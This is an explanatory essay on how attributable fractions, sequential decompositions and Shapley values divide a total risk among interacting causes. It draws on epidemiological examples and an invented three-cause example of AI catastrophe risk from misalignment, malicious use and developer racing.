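# Shapley values and sequential decompositions for dividing AI catastrophe risk among its causes

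## Why the separate shares of a risk do not add up

Sequential decompositions and the Shapley value are rules for dividing a total among the several causes that jointly produced it. Epidemiologists use them to divide cases of a disease among risk factors, and economists use them to divide inequality among its sources. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a coalition's gains among its members. The same rules could divide the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) among its possible causes.

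Writers on AI risk usually name several causes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misuse, where people do deliberate harm with AI, from misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted from it. They add systemic risks, which arise from how AI becomes part of economies and institutions, and amplifiers, such as racing between developers, which make all the other risks more likely and more severe. They warn that the categories are "not cleanly separable". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also describe misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as distinct pathways that interact, and they decline to combine them in one risk equation. It is therefore harder than it looks to say how much of the danger comes from misalignment. The difficulty is arithmetical, and its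 clearest examples come from medicine.

### What an attributable fraction measures

The attributable fraction of a cause is the proportion of a risk that would disappear if that cause went away and everything else ran its course. Levin introduced the measure in 1953 to gauge the effect of smoking on lung cancer, according to Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, a review that calls it "attributable risk" and mentions a literature with as many as 16 names for it. Write Pr(D) for the probability of disease in the population as it is, and Pr(D | no exposure) for the probability in the same population without the exposure. Then

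attributable fraction = [Pr(D) − Pr(D | no exposure)] / Pr(D).

If a town has 100 cases of a disease a year and would have 70 without smoking, the attributable fraction for smoking is 30%. The joint attributable fraction for a set of causes is the proportion of the risk that would disappear if all of them were absent.

Estimating a risk "without the exposure" requires choosing a reference state, the condition into which an analyst puts a cause when "removing" it. *Attributable risk from distributed lag models* describes it as a state that never occurred, in which the same population lives through the same situation and only the exposure has a different value. That value need not be zero. In a French study of oesophageal cancer that Benichou works through, the reference states were less than 40 grams of alcohol a day and less than 10 grams of tobacco. Relative to those levels, the attributable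 fraction was 70.9% for drinking, 32.4% for smoking, and 86.2% for the two jointly. Using total abstinence as the reference state could have given other figures. The choice is wider for AI. Removing racing between developers might mean no competition at all, or competition at the level of some earlier year, and these would reduce the risk by different amounts.

The fraction also counts only the cases that would not have happened within the study period without the cause, and the cause may have contributed to others. Benichou retells an example by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins. Among former soldiers whom a nuclear test had exposed to radiation, 24 developed leukaemia within 20 years, and six of them would have been free of it at the 20-year mark without the exposure, so the attributable fraction is 25%. The radiation may have caused only those six cases, or it may have brought all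 24 forward by five years and so contributed to every one. The data fit both explanations equally well. The time window must therefore be part of the definition of a cause's share of catastrophe risk, because a cause that only hastens a disaster has a large fraction over ten years and possibly none over a hundred.

### Cases that count twice

Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives a small example of what goes wrong when people add such fractions. Five people have died after differing exposures to hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol. Three of them would have lived without hepatitis C, and three would have lived without smoking. Adding these gives six, one more than the number who died, but four would have lived with neither exposure.

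A fuller example, which Benichou takes from the biostatistician Colin Begg, has two exposures. Each multiplies the risk of a disease by 9, and both together multiply it by 81. A quarter of the population has both exposures, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second and a quarter neither. In a population of 400 people, with 100 in each group, the expected numbers are these:

| Exposures | People | Risk | Cases | Prevented by removing the first | Prevented by removing the second | Prevented by removing both |
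|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 81% | 81 | 72 | 72 | 80 |
| First only | 100 | 9% | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Second only | 100 | 9% | 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 100 | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 25% | 100 | 80 | 80 | 96 |

Removing the first exposure leaves the people in the top row with only the second, so their 81 cases fall to 9. The 9 cases among people with only the first exposure fall to 1. This prevents 80 of the 100 cases, so the first exposure has an attributable fraction of 80%. By symmetry, so does the second. Removing both exposures leaves everyone with a risk of 1%, so four cases remain and the joint attributable fraction is 96%.

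The separate fractions sum to 160% and count 64 more cases than removing both exposures would prevent. The whole excess comes from the top row, where removing either exposure alone prevents 72 cases and removing both prevents 80. The cases counted twice are people who fell ill because they had both exposures. Removing either one would have kept them well, so they appear in both counts. The 64 is a net figure, because a few people in the top row might have fallen ill from either exposure alone and would then appear in neither separate count. In that case, as many as 72 people could appear twice. Benichou explains the excess in terms of reference levels. The comparison group for the first exposure includes people who still have the second, while the comparison group for the joint fraction has neither, so the sum mixes two baselines.

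Nobody can identify which patients in the ward are double-counted. That would require knowing what would have happened to each patient under every combination of exposures, which Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the person's latent causal type in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*. If we knew the type, we could apportion responsibility precisely. But each person experiences only one combination, so their method averages over the types a patient might have.

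The extreme case is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain only when a defective gene is combined with a common component of food. Removing either one prevents the disability, which is therefore 100% genetic and 100% environmental. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) traces this description to the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon in 1968. Separate fractions can also sum to less than 100%. If either of two causes would have been enough by itself, removing only one prevents nothing, so both separate fractions are zero although the joint fraction is 100%. Krieger's conclusion that the separate fractions must sum to more than 100% when different causes produce an outcome is therefore too strong.

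### When separate fractions do add

The biostatistician S. D. Walter worked out when the problem goes away. As Benichou reports the result, the separate fractions sum to the joint fraction only if at least one of two conditions holds. Either nobody has more than one of the exposures, or the effects of the exposures on risk are additive. For two exposures, additivity means

RR₁₂ − 1 = (RR₁ − 1) + (RR₂ − 1),

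where RR is the relative risk, the risk with the exposure divided by the risk with neither. Begg's numbers fail on both counts. A quarter of his population has both exposures, and the left side of the equation is 80 while the right side is 16. Had the two exposures together multiplied the risk by 17 instead of 81, his 400 people would have had 36 cases. Removing either exposure would have prevented 16 of them and removing both 32, and the sum would have come out right.

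*Attributing the burden of cancer at work* contains an apparent counterexample to the first condition. One exposure doubles the risk and affects 20% of a population, another triples it and affects 30%, and nobody has both. The paper gives separate fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, but a joint fraction of about 44.5%. The sum and the joint fraction differ because the paper uses Levin's formula, p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)], where p is the proportion of people with the exposure and RR is its relative risk. The formula is correct only if everyone without that exposure is at the baseline risk, and here many of them have the other exposure. By definition, each fraction is the share of the risk that removing the exposure would eliminate. If the baseline risk is 1 unit per person, 100 people carry 20×2 + 30×3 + 50×1 = 180 units. Removing the first exposure eliminates 20 units (11.1%),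 removing the second eliminates 60 (33.3%), and removing both eliminates 80 (44.4%). The separate fractions therefore sum to the joint fraction, consistent with Walter's condition.

That condition is of little use for AI, though. It requires a population whose members have different exposures, but a global catastrophe happens to one world, which can contain misaligned systems, malicious users and racing developers at the same time. The shares would then add up only if the causes' effects were additive, and the accounts of AI risk above mostly describe how the causes make one another worse.

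### Three causes of an AI catastrophe

With more than two causes, it helps to define a risk function v(S), the probability of catastrophe when only the causes in the set S are present and the others are in their reference state. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal score for explainable AI, uses a closely similar function, the expected outcome when the actions in a set are at their target level and the rest are at baseline. Three causes give eight possible sets, and the eight values of v are enough to calculate any attributable fraction, separate or joint.

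The following example and its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The causes are misaligned systems (M), malicious use (U) and racing pressure between developers (R). "Catastrophe" can mean an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, which is the threshold in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

| Causes present | Risk of catastrophe, v(S), in percentage points |
|---|---|
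| None | 0 |
| M | 4 |
| U | 2 |
| R | 0 |
| M and U | 8 |
| M and R | 10 |
| U and R | 2 |
| M, U and R | 20 |

Racing alone does no harm in this world, because developers who hurry towards something safe endanger nobody. When systems are misaligned, racing raises the risk from 4 points to 10. *Against racing to AGI* supports this kind of interaction, arguing that racing increases the other dangers because it puts being first ahead of reducing risk. The table matches the literature less well when racing is combined with malicious use but not misalignment. In that case racing adds no risk, although Grey and Segerie hold that amplifiers worsen every category of risk.

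Taking causes away from the full world, with its risk of 20 points, gives the fractions:

| Causes removed | Risk left | Points prevented | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| U | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| R | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| M and U | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| M and R | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| U and R | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| M, U and R | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Removing each cause separately prevents 18, 10 and 12 points of risk. These add up to 40 points, or 200% of the total risk of 20, because a catastrophe that needs two of the causes is counted twice and one that needs all three is counted three times. Adding the risks that each cause produces alone doesn't work either. Those are 4, 2 and 0 points, or 30% of the total, and the other 14 points exist only when causes combine.

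Each separate fraction is still correct. Without misaligned systems, the risk in this world would be 2 points. But according to Benichou, an attributable fraction shows how much prevention would achieve only if three conditions hold: the estimate is unbiased, the exposure is a cause and not just a correlate, and eliminating it leaves the other risk factors unchanged. The third condition is doubtful for AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, even though alignment need not do so in principle. If they are right, a real programme that eliminated M might also strengthen U and so prevent fewer than 18 points.

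People still want shares that sum to 100%, partly because the shares of a budget do. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, criticises a proposal to fund research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, so that a disease with 10% of the suffering would get 10% of the money. Fractions of 90% for one cause and 60% for another can't be used to divide a budget this way. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto were also drawn to shares that sum to 100% in their 1981 study of the causes of cancer. Krieger quotes their warning against "a neat balance sheet adding up to 100%" but points out that the best estimates in their own table add up to 97%. When Peto republished nearly the same figures in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more".

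Some rules do guarantee shares that add up to the total risk. One rule removes the causes in a fixed order and credits each with only the further risk that its removal prevents. Another, the Shapley value, averages those credits over every possible order. In the invented world, either rule would divide exactly 20 points among M, U and R. But removing M alone would still prevent 18 points, removing R alone 12 and removing U alone 10. These add up to 40, so the shares cannot all equal the risk that removing each cause alone would prevent.

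## Removing causes one after another: sequential attributable fractions

The sequential attributable fraction of a cause is the further proportion of the original risk that disappears when the cause goes after certain others have already gone. For a cause j and a set S of causes already removed,

SAF(j | S) = [risk with S removed − risk with S and j removed] / original risk.

When S is empty, this is the ordinary attributable fraction. According to *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020), Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced the sequential version in 1995. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) repeats an example from the 1995 paper, in which the attributable fraction for chronic cough was 41.2% for smoking and 51.2% for smoking and occupational dust together. If smoking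 is removed first, its share is 41.2% and dust's share is the remaining 10.0%. Both are shares of the original number of cases. If dust's share were instead calculated from the cases left after removing smoking, it would be about 17%, and the two shares would no longer add up to 51.2%.

With a fixed denominator they always add up, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Write r for the risk that remains and remove three causes in the order a, b, c:

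[r(none) − r(a)] + [r(a) − r(a, b)] + [r(a, b) − r(a, b, c)] = r(none) − r(a, b, c).

The middle terms cancel, leaving the original risk minus the risk with all the causes removed. Dividing this difference by the original risk gives the joint attributable fraction. The sum is the same for every order because each order begins with all the causes present and ends with all of them removed. Ferguson and colleagues point out that this follows from the definitions alone.

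The individual terms do depend on the order. In Begg's example of two exposures with identical effects, whichever goes first gets 80% and the other gets 16%. The three-cause AI example has six possible orders, which divide its 20 points of risk like this:

| Order of removal | Misalignment (M) | Malicious use (U) | Racing (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, R | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| M, R, U | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| U, M, R | 10 | 10 | 0 |
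| U, R, M | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| R, M, U | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| R, U, M | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Misalignment gets between 4 and 18 points, malicious use between 2 and 10, and racing between 0 and 12. An analyst could therefore present racing as irrelevant or as the largest source of danger without making an arithmetic error.

The differences come from the risk that the causes produce only in combination. Misalignment alone produces 4 points and malicious use alone produces 2, but together they produce 8, which is 2 more than their sum. Misalignment and racing together produce 6 points more than they do separately, and combining all three causes adds another 6. Each extra amount is an interaction surplus, the risk that a combination produces beyond what its members produce individually and in smaller combinations. Removing any member of a combination eliminates its surplus, so the whole surplus is attributed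 to the member removed first. In the order R, M, U, racing gets both surpluses of 6 points. Misalignment then gets its own 4 points and the 2-point surplus it shares with malicious use, and malicious use gets only its own 2.

Redundant causes have the opposite pattern, and whichever goes last takes everything.

The ranking of causes sometimes stays the same whichever is removed first. In the French study of oesophageal cancer that Benichou works through, drinking has the larger share in both orders. Its share is still 53.8% when smoking is removed first, while smoking's share is only 15.3% when drinking is removed first. In the AI example the ranges overlap, so ranking the causes requires a reason to prefer one order.

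### An order that someone plans to follow

The most practical reason to use a particular order is that somebody intends to remove the causes in that order. Benichou considers sequential fractions meaningful for prevention programmes that eliminate exposures one after another, and says the sensible orders depend on what a programme can do in a given population. Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, cites an Italian study of breast cancer. The study estimated that raising everyone's beta-carotene intake to a set minimum might have avoided 15.0% of cases, and that also raising vitamin E intake would have brought the total to 21.5%. A health department that had already decided on beta-carotene could expect the second measure to add 6.5 percentage points.

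Mason and Tu report that Eide and Gefeller advised starting with the factor that has the largest individual fraction. In the AI example that is misalignment, which gets 18 points, leaving 2 for malicious use and 0 for racing. Under this order, ending the race removes no further risk once systems are aligned. A government that expected a treaty against racing before any solution to misalignment would use the order R, M, U and get 12 points for racing, 6 for misalignment and 2 for malicious use. Both sets of numbers correctly forecast how much each step would reduce risk, but they don't measure how much of today's risk comes from racing, because racing's share of the same risk is 0 under one plan and 12 under the other.

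Even as forecasts, these fractions need care because, as Ferguson and colleagues note, they compare the actual population with one in which the risk factor was always absent. A real programme starts on a particular date, so a treaty that ended racing in 2030 would not remove the systems developers had already built in a hurry. Eide's thesis extends attributable fractions to interventions at different times, which is closer to what an AI policy planner would need. But AI policy has no single planner, and companies and governments work on several causes at once, so there may be no planned order to use.

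### One cause that produces another

A second argument for using a particular order is that one factor can cause another. Smoking in pregnancy makes low birthweight more common, and low birthweight makes mild intellectual disability in children more common. Mason and Tu argue that part of the harm from low birthweight should therefore count as harm from smoking. Their method takes the factors in causal order and assigns the earlier one its full attributable fraction, including the harm it does by making the later one more common. It assigns the later factor what that factor would still have contributed if the earlier one had not affected its frequency.

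In their first numerical example, factor A makes factor B 1.2 times as common, and the effects of the two on risk are additive. A gets 26.67% of the cases and B gets 18.33%, which makes 45% jointly. The figures fit a population of 2,750 children with 50 cases, so it is possible to work out what the opposite order would have given:

| Order of removal | Cases A prevents | Cases B prevents | Total |
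|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 13.3 (26.67%) | 9.2 (18.33%) | 22.5 (45%) |
| B, then A | 12.5 (25%) | 10 (20%) | 22.5 (45%) |

The two orders assign 0.8 of a case to different factors. This share represents children who had B because of A and then developed the disability because of B. Removing either factor would have prevented the disability, but without A they would not have had B. This asymmetry seems a fair reason to credit A with these cases.

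The reason does not apply to interaction, which Mason and Tu treat separately. Whether one factor produces another is a different question from whether either changes how harmful the other is. In another of their examples, A and B are unrelated, and their separate effects predict 20 cases among people who have both, but only 12 occur. The method assigns A and B 33.33% of the 42 total cases between them and leaves a further 19.05% (8 cases) as an interaction term that belongs to neither.

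Those two factors overlap, whereas Begg's exposures amplify each other. Applying the same formula to Begg's exposures gives 80% to each and −64% to their interaction. The formula credits each exposure with the whole joint effect, and the negative term corrects for the double-counting. So the method assigns the harm that one factor does by producing another, but it has no rule for dividing an interaction. A sequential fraction does include the interaction but gives all of it to one factor, so Mason and Tu are not quite right to criticise Eide and Gefeller for not allowing for interaction at all.

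Ferguson and colleagues handle causal chains in another way. They use a diagram of which factors affect which others, and simulate each removal along with its effects on every factor downstream. A change of diet, for instance, also changes how many people have high blood pressure. In their stroke data, allowing for such effects raised the fraction attributed to physical inactivity, at least when inactivity was removed first. This method improves the estimate of the risk left after each removal, but it does not determine the order of removal. They average over randomly sampled orders, including orders that remove a consequence before its cause.

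### Admitting only some orders

The Shapley value averages over every order, but several variants leave out the orders that conflict with what is known about causes. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (1993) considers games in which only coalitions that respect a given precedence among the players can form, and derives a unique value for them. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) applies a similar restriction in machine learning, where the Shapley value divides a model's prediction among its input features.

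Their orders describe adding features, which is the reverse of removing them. Their distal approach allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and it favours explanations in terms of root causes. The proximate approach requires the opposite and favours immediate causes. They tried the distal approach on a neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Age, sex, race and native country had to come before education, marital status and the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn help to predict income.

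Frye and colleagues then reversed the order, adding department before gender, to test for discrimination in invented data on college admissions. Gender influenced which department people applied to, and some departments were harder to enter than others. Gender's share vanished in the data where the choice of department explained the whole gap between men and women, but not in the data where men also received more referrals. The researchers knew that sex or gender came first causally in both experiments, but their choice of order also depended on what they wanted to learn. They added it first to measure how much it mattered in total, and last to test whether it still mattered once the department was known.

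The choice of orders can matter a good deal with real data. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions of relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer. The model scored 0.754 on the C-index, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging over all orders credited genes with 0.130 of this score and disease stage with 0.091. Requiring genes to come before disease stage changed the shares to 0.173 and 0.062. The authors warn against interpreting such values causally without further assumptions.

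*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more worrying example, in which an outcome occurs when exactly one of two binary inputs has the value 1. When the outcome occurs, the ordinary Shapley value gives each input a credit of 1/4. If the first input is then assumed to precede the second, with a causal effect of zero strength, no probability changes, but the asymmetric shares jump to 0 and 1/2. Heskes and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, and that symmetric ones are much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model. Estimates of AI risk seem to need protection against such mistakes more, since nobody knows how strongly most of the causes affect one another.

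The usual axioms for a fair division don't single out an order either. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states a theorem of Weber's that shows this. If we drop the requirement that interchangeable players get equal shares, forbid negative shares whenever adding players never lowers the total, and keep the other standard axioms, the permitted rules are exactly the weighted averages over orders, with any weights. All six rows of the AI table therefore satisfy these axioms, as does every mixture of them.

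### Does racing come before misalignment?

Racing arguably contributes to misalignment, since developers who neglect safety work to be first may well produce more misaligned systems. But misalignment could also affect racing. A company that expected its rivals' systems to be misaligned might hurry to get ahead of them, while an alarming incident might persuade governments to slow everyone down. Over several generations of systems, each could affect the other. For such a cycle, according to Heskes and colleagues, asymmetric Shapley values treat both causes equally and coincide with the symmetric ones.

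Suppose, though, that the influence runs only from racing to misalignment. Requiring one of these causes to go before the other leaves three of the six orders, and averaging over those three gives:

| Orders admitted | Misalignment | Malicious use | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing removed before misalignment | 4.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Misalignment removed before racing | 15.3 | 4.7 | 0 |

Mason and Tu start at the top of the chain, so their method would remove racing first. The distal approach of Frye and colleagues would add racing before misalignment, which is equivalent to removing misalignment first. Both methods aim to credit the root cause, but the first gives racing half of the risk and the second gives it none.

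The reason is that Frye and colleagues use a different function. They let the features not yet added vary with those already added, so a root cause gets credit for what it brings about. The risk function v(S) instead holds every absent cause in its reference state, so adding racing first measures only what racing does in a world without misaligned systems, which in this example is nothing. Using Frye and colleagues' distal order without their function therefore gives the reverse of what they intended.

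A better calculation would let misalignment depend on racing, as Ferguson and colleagues let blood pressure depend on diet. Suppose that without racing, developers would have a 50% chance of avoiding misalignment altogether. Removing racing first would then leave a risk of 5 points, the average of 8 points with misalignment and 2 without it. Racing would get 15 points, misalignment 3 and malicious use 2. Removing misalignment first would still prevent 18 points, and removing racing next would prevent none.

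Three of racing's 15 points come from its role in producing misalignment. Mason and Tu's argument applies to these, and it is reasonable to credit them to racing. The other 12 arise because racing makes misalignment more dangerous, with or without malicious users. They require both racing and misalignment, and the fact that racing came first is no reason to assign them to either.

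## Averaging over every order: the Shapley value as an attributable fraction

When neither a plan nor a causal argument favours one order of removal, an analyst can calculate the shares in every order and average them. In the three-cause AI example, misalignment's shares in the six orders are 18, 18, 10, 4, 6 and 4 points, which average 10. Malicious use and racing average 5 points each. The shares in every order add up to 20 points, so the averages do too. Misalignment therefore gets 50% of the risk and the other two causes get 25% each.

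A cause's average attributable fraction is the mean of its sequential fractions over all orders. Multiplying it by the total risk gives the cause's Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players can form coalitions. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the causes are the players, and the risk they produce together replaces a coalition's gains.

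The averages add up to the joint attributable fraction, which need not be 100%. In Begg's example of two exposures, each gets 80% in one order and 16% in the other, so each averages 48%. Together they account for 96% of cases, and the remaining 4% would occur without either exposure.

### Weighting the orders

An order of removal read backwards is an order of adding causes, and every cause gets the same credit either way. The usual formula adds them. For a cause j among n causes,

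Shapley value of j = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of causes in S. The second bracket is the risk that j adds to a world that already contains S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before j. There are |S|! ways to arrange the causes before j and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders in all. For misalignment, the calculation looks like this:

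| Causes already present | Risk that misalignment adds | Proportion of orders | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| U | 6 | 1/6 | 1.00 |
| R | 10 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| U and R | 18 | 1/3 | 6.00 |
| Total | | 1 | 10.00 |

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, points out that these weights make every coalition size equally likely. The risk that misalignment would add if there were no other dangers therefore has a weight of one third and contributes 1.33 of misalignment's 10 points. Only the last row describes removing misalignment from the example, where all three causes are present.

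### Splitting each surplus equally

The same shares also come out of a calculation that doesn't mention orders. It starts from the interaction surpluses, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1959 and called dividends. Dehez builds them up step by step. The surplus of a single cause is the risk it produces alone. For a pair, subtract the two single risks from the joint risk, so that misalignment and malicious use have a surplus of 8 − 4 − 2 = 2. For all three causes, subtract every smaller surplus from the total:

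20 − (4 + 2 + 0) − (2 + 6 + 0) = 6.

Dividing each surplus equally among the causes that produce it gives the following shares.

| Combination | Surplus | To misalignment | To malicious use | To racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 4 | | |
| U | 2 | | 2 | |
| R | 0 | | | 0 |
| M and U | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| M and R | 6 | 3 | | 3 |
| U and R | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| M, U and R | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

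The two calculations agree because averaging over all possible orders divides each surplus equally among the members of its combination. In any one order, the surplus appears only when the last member arrives, and that member is credited with all of it. Each member arrives last equally often, so a pair's surplus is split into halves and a trio's into thirds.

Racing gets a quarter of the risk, or 5 points, although it does no harm alone. All 5 points come from combinations that include misalignment. Malicious use also gets 5 points, but it would produce 2 points of risk even if no other cause were present. With every cause present, removing racing would prevent 12 points of risk and removing malicious use would prevent 10.

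A surplus can also be negative when causes overlap. If either of two causes alone would be enough to cause a disaster, each has a surplus of 100% and the pair has a surplus of −100%. Subtracting half of the overlap from each cause's 100% leaves each with 50%. This seems more sensible than their separate attributable fractions, which are both zero.

Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, compared two ways of dividing a disease risk among its causes: splitting the interactions using chosen weights, and deriving the shares from axioms, as in game theory. They found that the game-theoretic shares are the same as those from equal weights, for both relative risk and attributable risk. According to Dehez, Harsanyi had already shown this for games in general. Price and MacNicoll conclude that the real problem is to choose meaningful weights. They are right, because unequal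 weights would also give shares that add up to the total. The case for splitting the interactions equally therefore has to rest on the axioms behind the Shapley value. This matters in the AI example because the interactions make up 14 of the 20 points.

### One patient with two exposures

Luo and colleagues also use equal splitting, to ask how much smoking is responsible for a smoker's lung cancer if the patient also worked with asbestos. This case resembles AI catastrophe more closely than a population study does, because all the causes are present in one patient, as they would be in one world. In their data, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Smoking alone therefore adds 0.83 percentage points, asbestos alone adds 0.55, and the combination adds a further 3.01. Splitting those 3.01 points equally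 attributes 51.8% of the total risk to smoking and 45.6% to asbestos. The other 2.7% is the baseline risk.

Luo and colleagues report the same shares, but they calculate them by averaging over the causal types a patient might have. If only one exposure mattered, it gets all the responsibility. If the cancer needed both, or if either would have been enough, each gets half. Assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone, the data imply only that between 66.7% and 78.9% of such patients needed both exposures and that up to 12.2% would have fallen ill from either one alone. But each exposure gets half the responsibility in both groups, so the shares don't depend on the unknown proportions.

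With three causes, the Shapley value no longer always gives equal shares to every cause that matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires misaligned systems together with either malicious users or racing developers. The value gives misalignment two thirds of the responsibility and each of the others one sixth. When the causes are added in a random order, misalignment completes the set of causes needed for catastrophe unless it comes first, in which case whichever cause comes second completes it.

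### From game theory to heart attacks

Epidemiologists arrived at this rule more than once. *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* (1985) used game theory to propose a way of allocating risk among interacting factors, and justified it as the only one that satisfies three principles of risk accounting. Eide and Gefeller introduced the average attributable fraction in their 1995 paper on sequential fractions. In 1997 Matthias Land and Gefeller identified it as the Shapley value and applied it to heart attacks.

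*Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2003) reports their results for smoking and abnormal levels of three kinds of cholesterol. Without these four factors, the rate of heart attacks would be 77% lower. The Shapley shares of the original rate are 40.5% for LDL cholesterol, 21.1% for smoking, 8.0% for VLDL cholesterol and 7.4% for HDL cholesterol, which add up to 77%.

The method spread slowly. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, counted 46 citations of the 1995 paper by September 2008, only 20 of them from articles that used the method. They applied it to American survey data on 2,217 people aged 40 or over, 279 of whom had cardiovascular disease. Using Levin's formula separately for each of seven risk factors gave fractions that summed to 259.8%. Removing the factors one after another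 gave a total of 90.3% in every order, but the share attributed to being 60 or older was 54.0% when that factor was removed first and 13.3% when it was removed last. Its average share over all 5,040 orders was 30.9%.

Rückinger and colleagues regard the averages as the most plausible of the estimates they compared, and the averages do avoid a total above 100%. But the 30.9% for old age comes from comparing the sample with one in which everybody has the risk of a person between 40 and 59. Nobody can remove old age, so the figure doesn't predict what prevention could achieve.

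### Calculating the average when there are many causes

Ten causes can be removed in 3,628,800 different orders. An exact calculation doesn't have to go through every order, because the effect of removing a cause depends on which others have already been removed, not on their order. It only has to cover the 1,024 possible sets of causes, but with 25 causes there are more than 33 million sets. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, therefore average over a random sample of orders.

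The error from sampling is roughly the standard deviation of a cause's share across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders drawn. In their simulated genetic disease with 25 causes, that standard deviation was about 0.01, so 384 orders were enough to keep the error within 0.001 at 95% confidence. They suggest that 1,000 orders are enough in most settings. Sampling 1,000 orders took about two minutes on a desktop computer, while an exact calculation would have taken more than three years.

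For AI risk, the lack of data is a bigger obstacle than computing time. An analyst can sample orders only with a model that gives the risk for any set of causes the sample requires. Epidemiologists fit such models to data on thousands of patients with different combinations of exposures. Nobody has data on worlds with racing but without misalignment, so someone would have to estimate most values of v(S) by judgement, and ten causes would require more than a thousand judgements.

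### Ten causes of stroke

Ferguson and colleagues applied the method in 2020 to INTERSTROKE, a study in 32 countries that compared stroke patients with people of similar age, the same sex and the same region who had not had a stroke. They used only the patients with ischaemic strokes, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain, and examined ten risk factors in 10,000 randomly sampled orders. Their causal diagram has several stages. Habits and stress can affect blood pressure, blood lipids and waist-to-hip ratio, which in turn can affect heart conditions and diabetes. Any of these factors can affect stroke directly. They calculated the averages once with direct effects only and once with the indirect effects as well:

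| Risk factor | Direct effects only | With indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Physical inactivity | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Blood lipids | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Diet | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Smoking | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Heart conditions | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Stress | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Alcohol | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Diabetes | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The joint fraction is 88.6% in both calculations, so if one factor's share rises, the others' combined share must fall. Inactivity gains 3 percentage points because exercise also improves some of the later factors, such as blood pressure, whose shares shrink. The average captures only part of this indirect effect because inactivity is removed before high blood pressure in only half of all orders. In those orders, it gets credit for the cases that lower blood pressure would prevent. In the rest, high blood pressure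 has already been removed, so inactivity can no longer act through it.

The same happens in the AI example. Suppose again that, without racing, developers would have a 50% chance of avoiding misalignment altogether. Averaging over all six orders then gives racing 6.3 points instead of 5, while misalignment falls from 10 to 8.8 and malicious use from 5 to 4.8. Racing gains much less than when it always goes first, in which case the same assumption raises its share from 12 points to 15.

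The stroke shares also depend on the form of the statistical model. For simplicity, Ferguson and colleagues included no interaction terms. Even without them, logistic regression, the kind of model they used, approximately multiplies the factors' effects on the risk of a rare disease. Nobody separately estimated how harmful each combination of factors was, so the surpluses that the Shapley value divides follow largely from the choice of model. An analyst who multiplied the effects of AI's dangers together would be making a similar assumption.

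Ferguson and colleagues also acknowledge that it is not always clear what removing a factor means. For diet, they imagined everyone having a diet score in the healthiest third of the study's scores. Many different diets would achieve this, and they might have different effects on stroke. "Removing misalignment" is at least as vague as removing an unhealthy diet.

### How far the shares vary between orders

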